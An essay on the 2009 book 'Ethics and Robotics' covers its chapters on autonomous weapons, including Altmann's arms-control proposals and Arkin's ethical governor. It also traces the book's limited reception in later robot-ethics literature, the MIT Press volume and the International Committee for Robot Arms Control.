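In preventive arms control, states agree to limit a military technology before they widely deploy it. Altmann uses three groups of criteria to assess whether a new weapon would endanger arms-control treaties and the laws of war, destabilise relations between possible opponents, or threaten people, society or the environment, even in peacetime.

In the 2009 chapter he applied these criteria to uninhabited vehicles, meaning aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no one aboard, steered remotely or by their own software. His preliminary recommendations followed his earlier work on military nanotechnology. Ideally, he argued, states would ban all armed uninhabited vehicles. Failing that, they would ban autonomous attack, very small vehicles, new types of carrier for nuclear weapons, and weapons in space.

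His best argument is that armed robots could make a crisis less stable, which would hold even if every robot obeyed the laws of war. In a crisis, two rival states might fly armed uninhabited aircraft near each other along a border. A delay of a few seconds in the radio link could mean losing an aircraft before it fires, so both sides have a reason to let the aircraft react by themselves. If one side's software mistakes an unclear event for an attack and fires, the other side's aircraft may fire back and start a war that neither government chose. Nobody can predict how the two systems will interact, and the rivals are unlikely to test them together.

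Altmann also used this argument to answer Germany's defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, who argued in 2012 that it makes no ethical difference whether a pilot sits in a cockpit or in front of a monitor. In the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung booklet, Altmann replied that if a type of weapon makes war more likely, any ethical assessment of it should take that into account.

By 2013 he had turned the preliminary ideas into a detailed scheme:

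- an explicit rule in the laws of war that a human must decide on each attack, with exceptions for some existing automatic weapons, such as those that defend ships at close range;
- a ban on vehicles smaller than about 0.2–0.5 metres, armed or not, except for a few civilian uses such as searching collapsed buildings;
- ceilings on the numbers of larger, remotely controlled armed vehicles, by category and weight.

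His model for the ceilings was the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited tanks, combat aircraft and other major weapons, and its negotiators worded the definitions to cover vehicles with or without a crew. But a tank counted only if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes, so states could add lighter armed robots without limit. The treaty has since become a much weaker precedent, because Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

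Inspectors could check most of these limits by visiting bases, counting vehicles and looking for bomb bays and weapon mounts. The ban on autonomous attack is harder to check, since a small software change can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous. Altmann therefore wanted states to record all sensor, communication and control data around each attack and give them to the International Committee of the Red Cross soon afterwards, an idea he credited to Asaro. The proposal depends on a state at war handing over genuine records, but investigators already have to check compliance with many of the laws of war after the fact.

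### Weber and the language of ethical machines

Arkin proposed a technical way to meet the standard that Lin and colleagues adopted from him. He assumed that nobody could prevent autonomous weapons, so he wanted engineers to program them to obey the laws of war. An "ethical governor" would check every decision to attack. Since the robot would not need to protect itself, it could hold its fire where a soldier would shoot, or even sacrifice itself. After an attack that killed too many civilians, something like "remorse" would change its behaviour.

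Lin and colleagues argue that armies will be tempted to let robots defend themselves rather than sacrifice themselves, because each robot costs from $100,000 to several million dollars and an enemy who captures one intact can reprogram it. Armies will then lose some of the restraint that made robots attractive.

In *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines*, Weber (2009) treats talk of ethical machines as rhetoric, the art of persuasion. An engineer can make a robot fire less readily after civilians have died, but calling this "remorse" suggests that the robot feels sorry. Altmann reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey considered such words a Trojan horse, a way of getting people to accept autonomous weapons. *Mors Ex Machina*, a critical study of Arkin's programme for the US Army Research Office, adds that scholars of organisations tend to study the military as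 an organisation and neglect the killing it organises.

In her later paper *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'*, Weber asks whether drones, targeted killings and networked warfare are weakening the laws of war. She cites an estimate by Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann that 82 drone attacks in Pakistan between January 2006 and October 2009 killed 750 to 1,000 people, about a third of them civilians. A Pakistani newspaper counted 687 civilians and only 14 wanted al-Qaeda leaders killed in 60 strikes over much of the same period, which would mean 98% of the dead were civilians. Bergen and Tiedemann's lower share is more believable because the newspaper's count includes no ordinary fighters, but there was no official count. The CIA flew some of the drones in secret, and the United States was not at war with Pakistan.

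People chose the targets in those attacks, so the deaths are no evidence that an autonomous weapon would do worse. Arkin could use them to argue for his governor. But they also point to a gap in his plan, because human rights law applies outside an armed conflict and restricts killing far more tightly than the laws of war do. A robot that followed the laws of war perfectly could still take part in an unlawful killing, since its governor would check how it attacked but not whether its government had the right to fight there.

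Weber still writes about what such programs leave out. Her chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) discusses the carbon footprint of future air combat systems and the rare earth elements they use.

### The human benchmark

Lin and colleagues' approach depends on comparing robots with soldiers. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) partly supports the comparison. Human decisions in battle are also opaque, shaped by fear, memory and lack of time, whereas a machine can record what it considered and which options it rejected. A court could use that record against a commander. On this view, the ethical problem is that the machine's behaviour may not be predictable enough.

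Predictability is a different standard from average behaviour. An officer has some idea of how a frightened platoon will go wrong, and its members won't all go wrong in the same way. A thousand robots with the same software might all mistake a camera tripod for a rocket launcher on the same day, even though they could still behave better than the platoon on average over a year.

An essay in Defense One (2015) rejects a human standard for another reason. It argues that nobody demands that a bullet or a military dog show moral respect for its target, so demanding this of a robot is a category mistake, and that the moral reflection may belong in the weapon's design. The comparison with a bullet is weak because a soldier chooses where to aim a bullet, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets.

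Even Altmann did not reject the benchmark completely. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview from about 2010, he granted that if robots consistently performed better than humans, one could argue that the laws of war would require replacing the humans. He did not expect this for one or two decades, citing fifty years of slow progress in AI. AI has advanced much faster since then, which weakens his reason. But he also warned that machines at or above the human level would bring dangers far beyond war, and might justify a ban on developing them.

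The benchmark is reasonable for judging a single attack, but it is a poor guide to whether an army should have the weapon, because it leaves out how often governments will use the weapon and how two such weapons will react to each other.

### Programming the laws of war

Lin and colleagues doubt that the laws of war are consistent and clear enough to program, as Arkin's plan requires. Some rules are easy to program, such as a ban on attacking listed hospitals. The difficult ones require judging who is a fighter, who is surrendering, and how much harm to civilians is excessive. Arkin wrote in 2009 that it was too early to tell whether he would succeed. Elke Schwarz was still writing about the challenges of "algorithmic ethics" for such weapons in the 2025 collection to which Weber contributed.

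One proposal is to avoid the difficult rules by confining the weapon to a "kill box", an area in which scouts have found only military targets. Altmann objected that refugees might walk into it. Someone would have to keep watching the area, so the army would lose most of the benefit of autonomy.

Engineers could put Arkin's governor in a drone whose human operator still decides on each attack, which would satisfy Altmann's rule. The software's task would also be much easier than in a weapon that chooses its own targets. Such a weapon has to recognise when an attack is lawful, whereas a program that can only block attacks is useful even if it recognises only some of the unlawful ones.

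### Guiding or prohibiting

Altmann's rule needs the agreement of states, which still had not agreed on a rule in late 2026. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked this. Activists also accused the United States of resisting stronger language. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

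States could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum. Altmann pointed in 2013 to the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments concluded over military objections, largely because of the civilian victims. But the United States and Russia never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use and sale, but it would do little about the fleets of two rival states that did not join.

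Lin and colleagues' case has also weakened. They opposed a moratorium because the dangers seemed distant, but activists now say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflict zones. ABC News reports, however, that their use has not become widespread. Guiding the technology would still require diplomacy. Lin and colleagues noted that every country considers itself moral enough to develop such weapons first, and expected that stopping their spread would probably take new treaties and changes to the laws of war.

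## How the book was received

The book drew little attention, although several of its contributors later influenced the debates it covers. No scholarly review of the whole book seems to have appeared in English or German. The blog Moral Machines announced it on 1 November 2009 in a post that received no comments. The post included the publisher's description and named four contributors, Asaro, Lin, Bekey and Abney, all of whom worked in the United States.

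More people may have read the book's description than its essays. The library catalogue of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology uses the description as a summary of the book. In his 2017 interview with Capurro, Weng quoted its sentence about robots remaining dependent on human scrutiny and responsibility, and asked how, in that case, anyone could regulate "robo-morality". Capurro answered that regulating it means developing standards for how robots behave in different contexts and cultures, which he considered a smaller task than examining how a society develops and uses robots.

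### Citations in robot ethics

Spyros Tzafestas, an engineer at the National Technical University of Athens, reviewed the literature in *Roboethics: A Navigating Overview* (2016). He calls the 2006 journal issue "seminal" and summarises all thirteen of its articles, including the two by Asaro and Becker that became chapters of the book. He seems to mention the book itself in one sentence, about a recent work that takes the perspective of humans interacting with robots and covers health care and warfare. His wording is so close to the publisher's description that he almost certainly means this book. He says more about Capurro's argument that people envy robots, or envy those who own them. Capurro makes that argument in the book's closing essay, but he had also published the essay elsewhere.

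Tzafestas's *Editorial for the Special Issue on “ROBOETHICS”* (2018) clearly cites the book. The last of the editorial's eight references is the chapter by Lin and colleagues, listed with the book's title, editors and publisher.

Asaro's ideas feature more prominently in *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects* (2018), a review article that Tzafestas wrote for the same special issue. He takes the field's three fundamental questions from Asaro and, like him, puts preventing harm first and treats humans and robots together as a socio-technical system. But Asaro had made these points in 2006, so their influence can't be attributed to the book.

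The first version (2020) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists work by six of the book's eleven authors but none of their chapters from it. It cites the Navy report by Lin and colleagues, Asaro's work on predictive policing, and Tamburrini and Daniele Amoroso's work on autonomous weapons. The only work by Capurro it cites is a German article from 1993, in a passage about the religious undertones of talk about superintelligence.

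The introduction to the 2026 revision of the entry doesn't mention the book either. It recommends Tzafestas's overview among several surveys and names a 2017 volume edited by Lin, Abney and Ryan Jenkins as a standard collection of papers. The omission is weak evidence about the quality of the 2009 book. The same introduction dates the first book on machine ethics to 2018, although Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* ten years earlier, and suggests that the field probably still has no canonical works.

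### The MIT Press volume of 2012

Three of the book's contributors, Lin, Abney and Bekey, soon edited another collection, *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*. According to East Carolina University's library catalogue, it has 386 pages, about three times as many as the 2009 book. It has 22 chapters instead of nine, and they are somewhat longer on average.

The preface to the MIT Press book, which Lin reprinted in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, says that a serious reader had to piece the debate together from books, journals, media articles and websites. The editors wanted to fill this gap with a single accessible source for university classes, policymakers, industry and the public. They do not mention *Ethics and Robotics*, to which all three had contributed three years earlier. But the gap was real, since the 2009 book has no chapter devoted to privacy,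 sexual relationships with robots or robot rights, and the MIT Press book has at least one on each.

The new editors also gave a whole part of their volume to programming ethics into robots, the project that Capurro and Nagenborg had set aside. In one chapter, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor develop a formal logic for controlling a lethal robot according to divine commands. Asaro is the only other author from the 2009 book with a chapter in the volume. Several contributors worked outside America, in Britain, Italy or the Netherlands, but none of the philosophers from the ETHICBOTS project took part.

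Unlike the earlier book, this one received a long review, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewers thought the book's clear organisation made the papers more valuable. They were impressed that Asaro had applied legal concepts such as culpability and intention to robots at three levels of autonomy, from remotely operated to fully autonomous. He had proposed this turn to law in 2006 and now worked it out in more detail. But the reviewers found the law section as a whole disjointed, because it jumped from military governance to legal theory to privacy without room to discuss any of them properly.

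The reviewers were harder on David Levy's chapter about robot prostitutes. Levy argued that people who accept vibrators have no good reason to object to sex robots. The reviewers replied that sex robots are different because they trigger people's social responses, a danger that Matthias Scheutz had described in the preceding chapter. Scheutz warned that people may bond with robots that cannot bond with them, and that a company could use such a bond to make its customers buy things. Becker had also worried about one-sided relationships with machines, but Scheutz adds a commercial motive for creating them, which makes the danger easier to believe.

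The volume also contains a reply by Wallach and Allen to critics of *Moral Machines*, in which they admitted that they may have encouraged the illusion of a technological fix for the dangers of AI. They wrote that they should have thought more about the settings in which robots operate "and about human responsibility for designing those contexts". This is close to the position of Capurro and Nagenborg's book, but there is no evidence that the book changed Wallach and Allen's minds.

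### The 2016 anthology

*Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (2016), an anthology of 35 previously published papers edited by Wallach and Asaro, includes nothing from the 2009 book. It does reprint three articles from the 2006 journal issue: Veruggio and Operto on roboethics, Asaro on what people should want from a robot ethic, and Marino and Tamburrini on learning robots. It also includes the survey of European rules by Nagenborg and colleagues. Asaro's article appears without his later argument that morality lies with the decision-maker.

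The anthology has separate parts for robot ethics (eleven papers) and machine ethics (eight). Capurro and Nagenborg had wanted to keep these subjects apart, and the division makes it easier to see that both are substantial fields. War is almost absent from the anthology and appears in none of its 35 titles, whereas a third of the chapters in the 2009 book are about it.

### Capurro, Nakada and Japanese views of robots

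In information ethics, Capurro himself did the most to keep attention on the book. He presented his survey of roboethics at the University of Tsukuba in Japan on 30 September 2009, published it in 2011 and kept updating it until July 2020. Its introduction cites the 2009 book twice, once for his definitions of ethics and robotics and once where he says that the comparative study of moral norms for robots in different cultures is still in its infancy. Because Capurro was citing his own book, these references are not evidence that others read it.

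The publisher promised a dialogue between Western and non-Western ethicists in its description of the book, but Nishida is the only Japanese author. Capurro continued the dialogue with Makoto Nakada of the University of Tsukuba, who had invited him to Japan several times. In 2013 they edited a research report on information ethics and roboethics in East and West, and in 2017 they edited another volume with Koetsu Sato.

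Capurro told Weng that the difference between the two traditions goes back to Descartes, who separated the human mind from the world outside it. Buddhism and Taoism do not start from this separation. Capurro also mentioned the Japanese concept of *ba*, or situation. Weng recalled an earlier talk in which Capurro had described the Buddhist view of robots as "one more partner in the global interaction of things".

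It is unclear how much this changes in practice. Suppose a care robot in a Japanese nursing home drops a resident. Someone who thinks in terms of the situation would look at the robot, the carer, the resident and the layout of the room together. But Asaro's socio-technical approach would lead to the same analysis without drawing on Buddhism. Seeing the robot as a partner would not make it answerable for the fall either, since Capurro holds that making machines morally responsible makes no sense in any culture.

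Culture probably has more influence on what people expect of a robot, such as whether it should greet residents or keep quiet. Capurro accepts that some global standards may exist, but thinks people will have to translate them for particular places. He borrows the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that moral and legal rules are a society's "symbolic immune system". Like a biological immune system, it can become dangerous if it fails to adapt. Robot ethics would then resemble immunology, with researchers monitoring what happens when engineers put such rules into machines.

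The contrast between East and West is also very broad. Two articles in the 2006 journal issue suggest other explanations for Japanese attitudes. Stefan Krebs examined the influence of comics such as *Astro Boy*. Naho Kitano emphasised animism and Japanese ethics, but also mentioned the large government budgets behind Japan's plan for a robot industry. Years of state promotion and friendly robots in comics could make people like robots whatever their religion. A comparison with Buddhist countries that have no such industry would help separate these causes.

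### The committee on robot arms control

Altmann and Asaro had a more visible effect on public debate through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) lists them as founding members with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The four recall in *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) that they met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one of them joining electronically, after reading each other's papers and finding that they had similar concerns.

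They do not say which papers these were or mention the book. The mission statement called for discussion of a ban on autonomous weapons, nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot weapons in space. Altmann also wanted to prohibit all three in his chapter, but he had worked on such limits before, so the similarity is better evidence of his own influence on the committee than of the book's.

The committee held a workshop in Berlin in 2010, where a majority demanded in a longer statement that at least one human be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force. Wallach and Allen were among its 21 signatories. Researchers who wanted to build moral reasoning into machines could therefore agree with Altmann that machines should not decide to kill.

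Human Rights Watch approached the committee in February 2012, and that October they and several other organisations decided to form a coalition for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Their Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formally began at the British Parliament in April 2013. By Altmann and colleagues' account, the committee helped to prepare the campaign, but governments began debating in earnest only after two events in November 2012: a report by Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, and, three days later, a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons.

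### Why the book remained little known

Nobody seems to have studied why the book had so little impact, so any explanation is an inference. It may have been less exciting because the editors preferred practical questions to the idea of machines that could reason morally. This is probably a minor reason, because many people read later work on care robots and autonomous weapons even though it offered no prospect of such machines.

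The book's title may have caused confusion. Capurro's closing essay has the same title, and the title of the 2006 journal issue, *Ethics in Robotics*, differs by one word. Capurro's own survey lists the journal issue as "Ethics and Robotics", and Tzafestas names Capurro as its editor, although three other people guest-edited it. A count of citations by title could easily mix up the book, the essay and the journal issue.

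Readers could also find much of the material elsewhere. The 2006 articles were free online, and the Navy report by Lin and colleagues was free and far longer than their chapter. Capurro's website has the book's introduction and his closing essay, with a note that a Spanish translation of the essay came out in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia chose the Navy report and the anthology chose Asaro's 2006 article, which fits this explanation. But the explanation applies to only four of the nine chapters, and Tzafestas cited the chapter by Lin and colleagues even though the longer report was available. Altmann's chapter had no known earlier version, but he published a fuller journal article in 2013, which gave later researchers less reason to look for the chapter.

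The MIT Press volume was probably the most important reason. It came out three years later, and its editors, three contributors to the 2009 book, had designed it for teaching. It had 22 chapters and short introductions to most of its sections, so a lecturer who wanted one book for a course on robot ethics had little reason to choose the older collection.
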